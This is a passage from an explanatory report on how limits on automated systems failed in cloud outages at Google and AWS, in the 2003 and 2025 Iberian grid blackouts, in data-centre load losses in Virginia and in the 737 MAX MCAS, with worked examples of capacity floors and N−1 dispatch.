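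Google announces the same blocks of internet addresses from several sites. Traffic normally takes the shortest route to one of them, and if that site fails, it goes to the next-nearest. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Incident #16007* (2016), engineers removed an unused block from the network configuration at 14:50 Pacific time, as they had done before without trouble. This time the change had reached one configuration file but not yet another, and the management software detected the mismatch. It should have kept the existing configuration, but a bug made it remove every Compute Engine block from the new one and begin sending that incomplete configuration to the network.

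Google had two safeguards for this situation. A canary step tried each new configuration at a single site and checked that the site still worked. A staged rollout then changed only a fraction of the sites at a time. The canary step correctly identified the configuration as unsafe, but a second bug stopped that result from reaching the rollout software, which treated the configuration as valid and continued.

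As each site received the configuration, it stopped announcing the addresses, and traffic moved to the remaining sites. At 18:14 a private-network service in one Asian region failed because fewer sites announced its addresses. Connections elsewhere slowed as traffic travelled further. Engineers began investigating what looked like a local fault, but they had not found the cause when the last site stopped announcing the addresses at 19:07. Within two minutes, more than 95% of incoming traffic was gone. The engineers then reversed the most recent configuration changes without waiting for a diagnosis, and service returned at 19:27.

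A simple example shows why the damage was hard to see. Suppose that 20 sites announce an address and any one of them can carry all the traffic. Every request still succeeds after 19 sites have withdrawn the address, but when the last site withdraws it, the success rate falls from 100% to zero. In the real outage, according to Nolan, test requests to the addresses also kept working until the last site withdrew them. The number of sites still announcing the address, however, falls at every step. In the example, a rule requiring at least 10 sites to keep announcing it would halt the rollout halfway through, before any user lost service.

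The rollout therefore limited how fast a change could spread but not its total effect. The imagined scheduler's rule of one building at a time has the same gap. The rollout software also continued when it received no result from the canary. If it had required explicit approval, the lost message would have stopped the rollout.

Google said it would monitor directly for falling capacity or redundancy, even while a service appears healthy. It would also compare the announced addresses before and after each change, and check that every configuration contains certain cloud addresses. By the evening after the outage, it had planned 14 engineering changes. The engineers' original command was correct, but ordinary automation acted on a wrong input, and two bugs together let the result reach every site.

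### Maintenance software that stopped Google's network controllers

The outage of 2 June 2019 began with Google's maintenance automation, which moves or stops the jobs running in a data centre when its power supply or network needs work. Each job has a label that specifies whether the automation should move it or stop it.

Google's network control plane, the software that manages routes through its network, also runs as a set of jobs. To protect it, Google divided the machines at each location into several logical clusters, each with its own copy of the cluster management software, and spread the network control jobs across them. The failure of one copy would then have no effect on network capacity. Google Cloud (2019) traced the outage to a combination of three faults:

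- The network control jobs in the affected regions had labels that told the maintenance software to stop them.
- The clusters running those jobs were eligible for a rare type of maintenance event.
- A bug allowed the maintenance software to stop several independent clusters at once, even clusters in different physical locations.

Google described the two configuration faults as normally harmless. Combined with the bug, they let a maintenance event at one location stop network control at several. The separate clusters had protected the network against the failure of any one cluster manager, but the same maintenance software could stop them all, so they shared a single failure domain.

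| Pacific time | Event | Minutes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | The maintenance event starts at one location | 0 |
| 11:47–11:49 | Users begin to lose service | 2–4 |
| 13:01 | Engineers know the cause and halt the maintenance software | 76 |
| 14:03 | They begin to distribute a rebuilt configuration | 138 |
| 15:19 | Network capacity starts to return | 214 |
| 16:10 | Full service resumes | 265 |

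(Google's account is not entirely consistent, because its section on customer impact dates the first lost traffic to 11:38, seven minutes before the event supposedly began.)

Google had designed the network to fail static, but within minutes the routes between some of the affected locations disappeared and the remaining links became congested. Google's engineers received their first alert two minutes after the failure began, so they had almost no time to act before users noticed. Virtual machines in four regions across North and South America became unreachable, and a fifth region lost up to a third of its packets.

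The congestion also slowed the repair, because the engineers' diagnostic tools used the same network. Some engineers travelled to secure facilities that Google keeps for catastrophes. After they had halted the maintenance software, restoring full service took more than three hours, about 70% of the total outage. Stopping every copy of the network controllers in a location had erased their configuration data, which the engineers had to rebuild and redistribute. In three regions, they had to release the gateways for customers' private networks from a protective state.

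An action that destroys the information needed for recovery is more dangerous than one operators can reverse, even if both stop the same number of jobs. The automation lacked a scope limit, a rule that no maintenance event may stop jobs at more than one location at a time. A rate limit of one cluster per hour could also have helped, but only if someone had noticed the network losing its controllers while it still appeared healthy.

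Google kept the maintenance software switched off until it could prevent the software from stopping jobs in several locations at once. It also promised that its cluster management software would reject such requests "regardless of origin". Because the check is in the system that receives the request, it also covers faulty tools written later. The network controllers would save their configuration, which Google expected to cut recovery time by a factor of about ten.

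Finally, Google said the network would "fail static" (keep running without its controllers) for longer, but did not say how long. In 2019 the engineers needed 76 minutes to find the cause and halt the software. A network that could run this way for only an hour would have failed before they finished, though a working network would have helped them diagnose the problem faster.

Nolan describes the outage as one dynamic control plane acting on at least two others, the network's controllers and the cluster management software. Her advice to use regional or zonal control systems where possible applies directly to the maintenance software, which lacked the separation that the network controllers already had. Of the three causes, this outage is an example of ordinary automation acting on wrong inputs. The wrong inputs were the maintenance software's configuration labels, and a bug widened its scope.

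### An empty address record at Amazon

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical address of one of DynamoDB's load balancers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and AWS constantly changes which of them receive traffic as it adds capacity or as machines fail.

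According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two kinds of program manage these changes. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a plan for which ones should receive traffic and in what proportions. The DNS Enactors apply the plans through Amazon's DNS service, Route 53. Three Enactors do the same work, each in a separate zone, so that updates can continue if one fails.

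Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later gave a more detailed account in a talk, which survives in a machine transcript by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Before an Enactor changes an endpoint, a name that customers' programs look up, it must obtain a lock that prevents the others from changing it at the same time. If another Enactor holds the lock, it waits and tries again. With plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration, the failure went roughly as follows:

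1. An Enactor starts work on plan 110 and checks once that it is newer than the plan in use.
2. It fails several times in a row to obtain a lock. Meanwhile the Planner produces many more plans, and the other Enactors apply them.
3. Another Enactor finishes applying plan 145 and starts a clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old.
4. The delayed Enactor finally obtains the lock and installs plan 110 on DynamoDB's main regional endpoint. Its check is long out of date, so nothing prevents the old plan from replacing the newer one.
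5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age, and the endpoint is left with no addresses.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The next plan should still have repaired the record soon afterwards. But each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it replaced, so that operators could go back to it. That plan no longer existed, and the software could not handle its absence, so every later update failed on every Enactor.

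The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and new connections to DynamoDB in Northern Virginia immediately failed. Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. They had so many alarms that it took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause, and many of their repair tools relied on a working Enactor. By 2:25 a.m. they had restored the records by hand. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their systems discarded stored copies of the empty record.

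Surfing Complexity (2025) points out that engineers had added the redundant Enactors, the locks, the clean-up and the rollback pointer to make the system more reliable. Testing was unlikely to reveal how these could combine to empty the record, because the failure was a race condition that needed unusual timing. After the outage, the team built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets software check every state a system can reach. They used it to show that later changes to the original design had introduced the race condition. A formal proof at the design stage would therefore not have prevented the outage.

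A capacity floor, which rejects any change that would leave an endpoint with fewer than a set number of addresses, could have stopped the deletion even if nobody knew about the race condition. The check would have had to run in the same transaction as the change, because an earlier check could go out of date, as the Enactor's did.

### How the outage spread to servers and load balancers

The database was back after about two and a half hours, but AWS's customers had problems for another twelve. Some of those problems came from automation that reacted badly to the recovery.

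EC2, the service that rents virtual servers, uses a manager program to track the physical machines that run them. The manager holds a temporary lease on each machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the DynamoDB outage, the leases gradually expired. Customers' existing servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

When DynamoDB returned at 2:25, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many machines that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result congestive collapse, and it has the features of a metastable failure. Engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 they began to restrict incoming work and restart some of the managers. This cleared the queues, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

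New servers could now start, but they had no network connection until a separate program, which had a backlog, sent them their network settings. The backlog lasted until 10:36 and meanwhile led another automated system to remove working capacity.

AWS's Network Load Balancers distribute customers' traffic across servers, and a health-checking system takes faulty parts out of service. On the morning of 20 October, this system brought new servers into use before their network settings had fully arrived. Some checks then failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The system removed them when a check failed and restored them when the next one passed. These constant changes overloaded the system and delayed its checks, which triggered automatic failover between zones and took more capacity out of service.

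Customers saw connection errors from 5:30. The engineers detected the problem at 6:52 and switched off automatic failover at 9:36, which returned all the healthy capacity to service and ended the errors. The failed checks also caused servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' code on request, to be terminated while EC2 was having trouble starting replacements. Reddit's autoscaler had failed in a similar way nine years earlier, when it treated servers with missing registrations as dead.

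AWS's load balancers already had one protection against false health checks. If every zone fails its checks, DNS continues to return all the zones' addresses, according to Kazuya's transcript, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, of a talk by two members of the load-balancer team. This does not cover a partial failure, so a false alarm in two zones can do more harm than one in all three. Suppose an application runs in three zones at two-thirds of capacity, as Amazon's engineers do with their own services. If false checks remove one zone, the other two run at exactly full capacity. If they remove two, the last zone receives twice the traffic it can handle. If all three fail their checks, the application keeps working because DNS still returns every zone.

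After the outage, AWS promised a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a zone failover. In the example, a limit of one zone would have kept the application within its capacity. But with that limit, if two zones really failed, some traffic would still go to a zone that cannot handle it.

### What Amazon has changed since

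AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide because the same race could have happened in any region. According to Howard, it had finished by 5:38 on the morning of 20 October. It had a tested fix for the race on 22 October, installed it in a first region on 24 October and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October. DynamoDB therefore served customers using frozen DNS settings for several days, whereas Google's network had lasted only minutes without its controllers in 2019. DynamoDB could not easily add capacity while the settings were frozen, but AWS plans capacity weeks or months ahead.

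AWS gave no date for the load balancers' velocity control, so it is less clear whether that control is in service. AWS also said it would test the EC2 manager's recovery procedure and use queue length to limit new work in the system that distributes network settings.

The reach of the DNS automation is harder to reduce. The Planner makes a single plan for a whole region, which AWS says greatly simplifies managing capacity shared by several endpoints. When the team designed the system, it considered separate DNS structures for each zone but rejected them because they would have made capacity harder to manage. In the talk, Howard reconsidered this choice and suggested that less accurate capacity planning might be acceptable in exchange for better isolation. He added that more complex systems tend to fail more often, so smaller units could replace a few large outages with many small ones.

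DynamoDB is also moving to cells, each with its own DNS name and DNS management. By October 2025, AWS had divided other parts of the service into cells, but not DNS management. The change depends partly on customers, who must update the software they use to connect.

Howard also questioned how often the automation needed to act. Most of the new plans added capacity or shifted traffic for routine reasons and could have taken hours without harm. With fewer plans, he said, the race condition would never have appeared. A rate limit on routine plans would have made the system safer in this case, although the bug would have remained. Urgent changes, such as moving traffic out of a failing zone, would need a separate fast path. But Howard warned that engineers cannot be sure a rarely used path will work in an emergency, and he left the choice open.

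### The five outages compared

All five outages involved a bug or a wrong input in a system that could act on too much at once. None happened because an optimiser pursued its objective too hard. In four of them the fault lay in ordinary automation or its data, and in the S3 outage a person typed the wrong input.

Optimisation played a part in two of the incidents. Reddit's autoscaler existed partly to save money, and Amazon's Planner covered a whole region partly because this made shared capacity easier to manage. Optimisation helps explain why the automation could act on so much, but not why it took a harmful action.

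These five cases cannot show how often hard optimisation causes outages, because they are well-known examples of excessive reach. Outage reports also tend to focus on the event that started the failure, so they may leave out an optimiser that had gradually used up headroom. The evidence for the remedies is limited too. The operators described what they had added or planned, but none reported how often the new limits had since blocked a harmful action.

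| Outage | What one action could reach | Missing limit | Added or promised afterwards | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine, April 2016 (18 minutes) | Address announcements at every site | A floor on the number of sites announcing the addresses; explicit approval from the canary | Monitoring of redundancy; checks on the content of each configuration | Ordinary automation: wrong input and two bugs |
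| Reddit, August 2016 (about 90 minutes, then 90 of degraded service) | Every server registered with the autoscaler | A cap on the share of servers terminated | An autoscaler that refuses to act on many servers at once | Ordinary automation: wrong input |
| Amazon S3, February 2017 (over 4 hours) | Servers of subsystems that the engineer did not mean to touch | A rate limit and a capacity floor | Both limits; smaller cells | A person's command through a tool with too wide a reach |
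| Google, June 2019 (up to 4 hours 25 minutes) | Network control jobs in several locations | A limit of one location at a time | Rejection of such requests from any source; saved configuration; longer fail-static operation | Ordinary automation: wrong configuration and a bug |
| Amazon, October 2025 (about 14 and a half hours) | All addresses for a regional database; load-balancer capacity in several zones | A floor on addresses; a cap on the capacity removed | A fix for the race; protection against incorrect plans; velocity control | Ordinary automation: out-of-date check, a bug and false health data |

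## How do power grids limit their own optimisers, and when has that failed?

Grid operators have limited their main optimiser in advance for decades, whereas cloud companies added many of their limits after an outage. The grid optimiser may choose the cheapest power stations only if the grid could lose any one line or station and keep running. Separate automatic devices disconnect equipment that is in danger. In the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, and in recent incidents in Virginia, these automatic disconnections caused or spread the problem.

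### Economic dispatch and the N−1 rule

Power stations have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. Economic dispatch is the calculation of how much each station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. Large American grid operators repeat it about every five minutes. An optimiser that minimised only cost would run the cheapest stations as much as possible and load the lines leading from them up to their limits.

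The N−1 rule requires a grid of N elements to keep working after the loss of any one of them. Operators add the rule to the dispatch calculation as a set of extra constraints:

minimise Σ cᵢ·pᵢ

subject to

- Σ pᵢ = D
- |f(l)| ≤ F(l) for every line l
- |f(l, k)| ≤ E(l) for every remaining line l after every single loss k

Station i produces pᵢ megawatts (MW) at a cost of cᵢ dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), and D is total demand. The flow on line l is f(l) when everything is working and f(l, k) after element k has failed. F(l) is the most the line may carry continuously. E(l) is its emergency rating, which may be higher because a line takes time to overheat. Each station has a minimum and a maximum output.

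The optimiser can change only the outputs pᵢ. Engineers set the ratings and the list of losses, so the N−1 rule limits the optimiser's authority.

Suppose two lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, bring power at $20 per MWh to a town that needs 150 MW. The town also has a local power station that costs $50 per MWh. Without the N−1 rule, the optimiser imports all 150 MW, which puts 75 MW on each line and costs $3,000 an hour. If one line then fails, the other has to carry 150 MW, which is 50% over its limit.

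Under the rule, either line must be able to carry all the imports if the other fails, which limits imports to 100 MW. The local station supplies the other 50 MW, and the cost rises to 100 × $20 + 50 × $50 = $4,500 an hour. Each line runs at half its capacity, as two servers sharing a load would have to if either might fail.

Emergency ratings relax the rule. If each line can carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, the town can import 120 MW, which cuts the total cost by $600 an hour to $3,900. If one line fails, the local station has 15 minutes to raise its output by 20 MW and bring the remaining line back to 100 MW. The town therefore depends on the station responding in time.

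The rule has two gaps. First, it covers the listed losses only one at a time. After each failure, operators have to adjust the grid until it could survive another, usually within 30 minutes in North America, and a second failure during that time can start a cascade. Second, the optimiser calculates the flows from a model of the grid and recent measurements. If either is wrong, the software may classify a dangerous dispatch as safe.

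### Relays and special protection schemes

A protective relay measures current and voltage at one point in the grid and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. It acts in a fraction of a second, without waiting for the control room, because a short circuit can destroy equipment before a person could respond. Faulty dispatch software cannot stop a relay from working. But the relay has only local readings, so it disconnects a line even when the rest of the grid depends on that line.

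A special protection scheme responds automatically to a failure in one part of the grid by acting on another part, such as by disconnecting a particular power station as soon as a particular line fails. Engineers study the failure and program the response in advance. In the town example, if one of the two lines failed, a scheme could cut off 50 MW of customers who had agreed to be disconnected. With this scheme in place, the town could import all 150 MW while both lines were working.

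| Arrangement | Imports | Local power | Cost per hour | After one line fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 150 MW | 0 MW | $3,000 | 150 MW on a 100 MW line |
| N−1 | 100 MW | 50 MW | $4,500 | 100 MW on the other line |
| N−1 with a 15-minute rating of 120 MW | 120 MW | 30 MW | $3,900 | 120 MW until the local station adds 20 MW |
| Special protection scheme | 150 MW | 0 MW | $3,000 | The scheme cuts 50 MW of demand, which leaves 100 MW |

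The scheme costs no more per hour than ignoring the N−1 rule, because it replaces spare line capacity with automation. The remaining line overloads if the scheme fails to act, and customers lose power unnecessarily if it acts on a false signal. In a grid with many such schemes, one scheme's response can also trigger another.

### How relays spread the blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. According to the joint US-Canadian task force, the grid in northern Ohio was still in a safe state at 3:05 p.m. Over the next 37 minutes, three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. The local utility, FirstEnergy, had not trimmed the trees enough.

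FirstEnergy's operators did not know how serious the situation was, because their alarm software had failed without warning about an hour earlier. The regional coordinator's program for estimating the state of the grid was also out of use for much of the afternoon, so nobody could properly check whether the grid would survive another loss, as the N−1 rule still required.

As smaller lines failed too, more power moved onto the Sammis–Star line, a major route into the Cleveland area. At 4:05:57 a relay disconnected it, although the line had no short circuit. This type of relay divides voltage by current. A short circuit makes the voltage fall and the current soar, so a low ratio normally indicates a fault. Engineers set some of these relays to cover distant lines as well, as a backup in case the relay or breaker nearest a fault fails.

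Suppose the ratio of voltage to current is 1 when a line carries its full rated current at normal voltage, and the backup relay trips below 0.6. A short circuit that cuts the voltage to 40% and raises the current to four times the rated value gives a ratio of 0.1, and the relay trips correctly. But an overloaded line with 85% of normal voltage and 150% of rated current gives 0.57, so the relay also trips, although the line could have carried the extra current for some minutes. Its power then moves to other lines, where the voltage falls and the current rises.

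After the loss of Sammis–Star, the cascade took about seven minutes and shut down more than 500 generating units. Investigators found that backup relays had disconnected 14 lines, and concluded that these trips made the cascade spread faster. But relays also protected equipment from damage, which made it possible to restore most of the power within a day or two.

This was ordinary automation misinterpreting correct measurements. No optimiser had pushed the lines past their limits. The task force also found a case for more automatic action, because cutting off about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed might have prevented the wider blackout. The area had no scheme to do this automatically when voltage fell, and the operators did not do it by hand.

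The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's grid standards, later ruled that relays generally may not trip because of load at up to 150% of a line's rating, even if the voltage has fallen to 85% of normal. A relay set at 0.6 would break this rule, and one set at 0.5 would comply. The lower setting allows larger overloads before the relay trips but makes some distant faults harder to detect.

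### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The trouble began in Spain with voltages that were too high, partly because some lines carried too little power, whereas in 2003 lines disconnected because they carried too much. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a web page from the association of European transmission operators, describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

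Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage around it when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published the final report on the blackout in March 2026. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the report, power and voltage oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage sometimes fell too low during the oscillations.

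Just after 12:32, large solar and wind plants cut their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. The cut therefore reduced the reactive power they absorbed. This pushed the voltage up, and automatic protection began to disconnect generators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
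| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, a further 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused others to disconnect. Both countries' emergency plans then cut off customers automatically, as designed, but engineers had written those plans mainly for falling frequency after a loss of generation. Disconnecting customers does not correct high voltage and can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines.

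The flow limits in the two-line problem would not have revealed this danger, because a lightly loaded line satisfies them. The optimiser would need separate constraints on voltage and on the reactive power available to control it.

### Too much automatic action or too little?

The disconnections suggest that automation had too much authority. Many generators had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, according to ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Some generators disconnected at voltages where the rules required them to stay connected, and others tripped without a delay to let a brief voltage spike pass. Small rooftop solar systems also shut down as the voltage rose, and neither the grid operator nor the local network companies could monitor most of them.

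Even correct settings would have left little margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV and allowed generators to disconnect above 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin was at most 5 kV. Under the usual European limit of 420 kV, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

The evidence that there was too little automatic action concerns voltage control. Spanish rules had renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, so they did not respond to voltage. Several large conventional generators failed to provide the reactive power required of them at least 75% of the time, and the rules set neither a speed of response nor a financial penalty. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. According to pv magazine, they also had no live display of the gap between the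 reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

The evidence better supports the second explanation. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy rotating generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026) quotes Damián Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, telling reporters that "the problem is not renewable energy, but voltage control".

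The panel's recommendations fit both explanations because they concern different devices. The panel recommended that generators regulate voltage automatically and that automatic control switch the shunt reactors. It also recommended that protection systems disconnect generators less readily and that new small solar systems be able to stay connected during periods of high voltage. A general rule to reduce or increase automation would have made part of the problem worse.

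The speed of output changes also mattered, because some plants had no limit on it and a sudden change could affect voltage as much as switching a large piece of equipment. The panel recommends smoothing such changes, which would in effect limit their rate. Output changes quickly partly because of market schedules, which are produced by optimisation. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, has also linked schedule changes at the top of the hour to oscillations. Cost optimisation may therefore have contributed to the blackout, but ordinary automation drove the cascade, partly because of wrong settings.

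Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, told Science Media Centre Spain that investigators could not get records of some early generator trips because the owners said they did not log them. Álvaro de la Puente Gil, another engineer at the university, considered the report technically sound but not a definitive reconstruction in every detail.

### Who was responsible for the Iberian blackout?

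The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and the companies involved blame each other. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator each have a representative on the panel, but experts from two unaffected countries led it.

In its press release *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), Red Eléctrica insists that it did not fail or break any rule in a way that led to the blackout. It cites at least nine generator disconnections while the transmission voltage was still within limits, and the panel's simulations, in which the blackout did not happen when conventional plants absorbed more reactive power.

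The power companies argue that Red Eléctrica had not arranged for enough plants to control the voltage. A study for their association, aelēc, calculated that the grid had only 60% of its usual margin for absorbing reactive power that day, and that Andalusia had 7.5% of its potential, according to Strategic Energy's *“The blackout could have been prevented,” states the latest aelėc report* (2025). The companies also say the operator knew of the voltage problems from earlier warnings.

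Both claims can be true. A dispatch with little reserve depends more on every plant doing what it should, and plants that underperform reduce a reserve the operator may have thought sufficient. The simulations show that more absorption would have helped, but not who should have provided it.

Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, opened dozens of sanction proceedings in April 2026, some of them about conduct on days other than that of the blackout. It stressed in its announcement that the proceedings do not in themselves attribute the blackout to any company (CNMC, 2026). By early December it had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches, and was preparing to send them to the companies, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases concerned very serious breaches, including one against Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent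 company.

Red Eléctrica has meanwhile operated the grid more cautiously, keeping more gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants running than would run under the market alone. The operator estimates that this had cost €666 million by spring 2026, which Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada* converts to about four cents a day for a customer on the regulated tariff. This is a real example of the kind of cost shown by the extra $1,500 an hour in the two-line example.

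A new, cheaper voltage-control service, in which generators follow voltage instructions from Red Eléctrica, may replace some of those plants. By April 2026, generators totalling 12.5 GW had joined, including 4.5 GW of renewable, waste and combined heat-and-power plants.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Large customers have protective automation too. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Equipment on the line disconnected it and then reconnected it several times, which is normal because many faults are brief. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection made the voltage dip again. NERC counted six dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

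Around 60 data centres responded by switching to their own back-up power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid at once. Their control systems counted the dips, and after three in quick succession many of the centres left the grid and stayed off. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), calls this logic "3 strikes you're out". Staff had to reconnect many of the centres by hand, which took hours.

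NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of this much demand. When demand suddenly drops, generation exceeds it and frequency rises. Voltage also rises because the lines carry less power. In 2024 neither reached a dangerous level, although operators had to bring the voltage down. Data Center Dynamics' headline, *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, therefore makes the incident sound more dangerous than NERC judged it.

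The data centres' ordinary automation protected their servers from a supply that seemed unreliable. The measurements were correct, and no optimiser or mistaken command was involved. Each data centre's response was sensible on its own, but because so many used similar logic and were exposed to the same dips, they formed a single failure domain. An N−1 study that removes the faulty line but assumes that customers stay connected would miss the larger loss, which was the data centres' demand.

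NERC's main response was to warn the industry. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* advises planners and operators to expect such losses even when grid protection clears a fault normally. NERC also set up a task force on large loads, and asked whether their owners should have to register with NERC and whether its reliability standards should change. In September 2025 it issued recommendations to utilities on studying and connecting large loads. A second review, which NERC (2026) announced in January, deals with similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines.

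In February 2025 northern Virginia lost another block of data-centre demand, about 1,500 MW according to PJM, the regional grid operator, or 1,800 MW according to NERC's chief engineer in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand moved to back-up power after a fault on a 230 kV line. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reported that this was the largest such transfer PJM had experienced and thought the likely cause was the data centres' sensitivity to voltage.

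PJM reduced generation and restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, when NERC allows 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid." In PJM's published account, he called them too sensitive to voltage.

A ride-through rule would limit this automation by requiring data centres to stay connected through voltage dips of a stated depth and length. It would also have to state how many consecutive dips they must tolerate, since three short ones were enough to disconnect them in 2024. Data-centre owners would bear some of the cost, because their batteries or power supplies would have to cover the dips without a transfer to back-up generators. Grid operators could instead plan for the loss of all the data centres in an area as one event, but they would then need enough generation that can be turned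 down quickly and more equipment to hold the voltage down.

### Learning software in control rooms

Grid operators have long let conventional software act without approval. Relays open breakers, and automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds to hold the frequency steady. Machine-learning software mostly has a smaller role in transmission control rooms, where it forecasts, summarises or recommends.

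In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a generative-AI program that analyses reports of equipment outages so staff don't have to search them by hand. The French operator RTE has run contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs relieve overloaded lines on a simulated grid by changing the connections inside substations. A 2021 contest also scored programs on whether they warned a human operator in time when they were likely to fail.

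In November 2019, engineers in China moved closer to direct control by installing a prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu provincial grid. The prototype used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Every five minutes, it read the grid's state and calculated adjustments to voltages and line flows. The published evidence consists of numerical studies on operating data, so it does not establish how safely the program would run a grid unsupervised.

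Rules in North America and the European Union are written on the assumption that people remain in charge. NERC requires certified operators in the control rooms that run the main North American grid. The EU's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, and requires such systems to have human oversight and a means of stopping them. Neither set of rules prohibits learned software from acting within limits that people have set.

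A program that only advises can still affect which power stations run. Operators often feed machine-learning forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand straight into the dispatch calculation. If a forecast overstates tomorrow's wind by 500 MW, the optimiser may schedule too few other stations, even though the forecasting program controls none of them. Reserves and the N−1 constraints limit the harm, provided that operators do not use the same mistaken forecast to set them.

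How much advice helps depends on how long staff have to act on it. In Spain, about ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the final rise in voltage, which was enough time for staff to respond to a warning by reconnecting shunt reactors. The grid began to fall out of step 22 seconds after the first large disconnection, and only automatic control could have responded in that time. If such control ever uses machine learning, a safety filter would have to check its actions just as quickly.

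## Why is a limit on each single action not enough?

Many limits apply to one action at a time, so they limit the total change only if the number of actions is also limited. If each action can change a system by at most A, n actions can change it by as much as n × A. On Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and in the US futures market, each step the software took was within its limit, but the steps added up to a large and rapid change. The N−1 rule instead limits the total flow on a power line, however many dispatch decisions contributed to it.

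### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit higher and farther forward. Near a stall, when the wing meets the air too steeply to keep its lift, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, and the pilots had to pull harder on the column. MCAS operated only while the pilots flew by hand with the flaps up.

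MCAS moved the stabiliser by an amount that depended on speed and angle of attack. It had no objective function to minimise, so it was a controller rather than an optimiser.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, MCAS, an ordinary automated flight-control function, activated repeatedly because of false data from one angle-of-attack sensor.

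### How a few activations used up the stabiliser's range

Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it farther.

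Gates (2019) explained in the Seattle Times article *How FAA delegated a pivotal 737 safety analysis to Boeing* that the stabiliser can move just under 5 degrees nose-down. One activation used about an eighth of that range at the old limit and half at the new one, so two activations without correction reached the end of the range.

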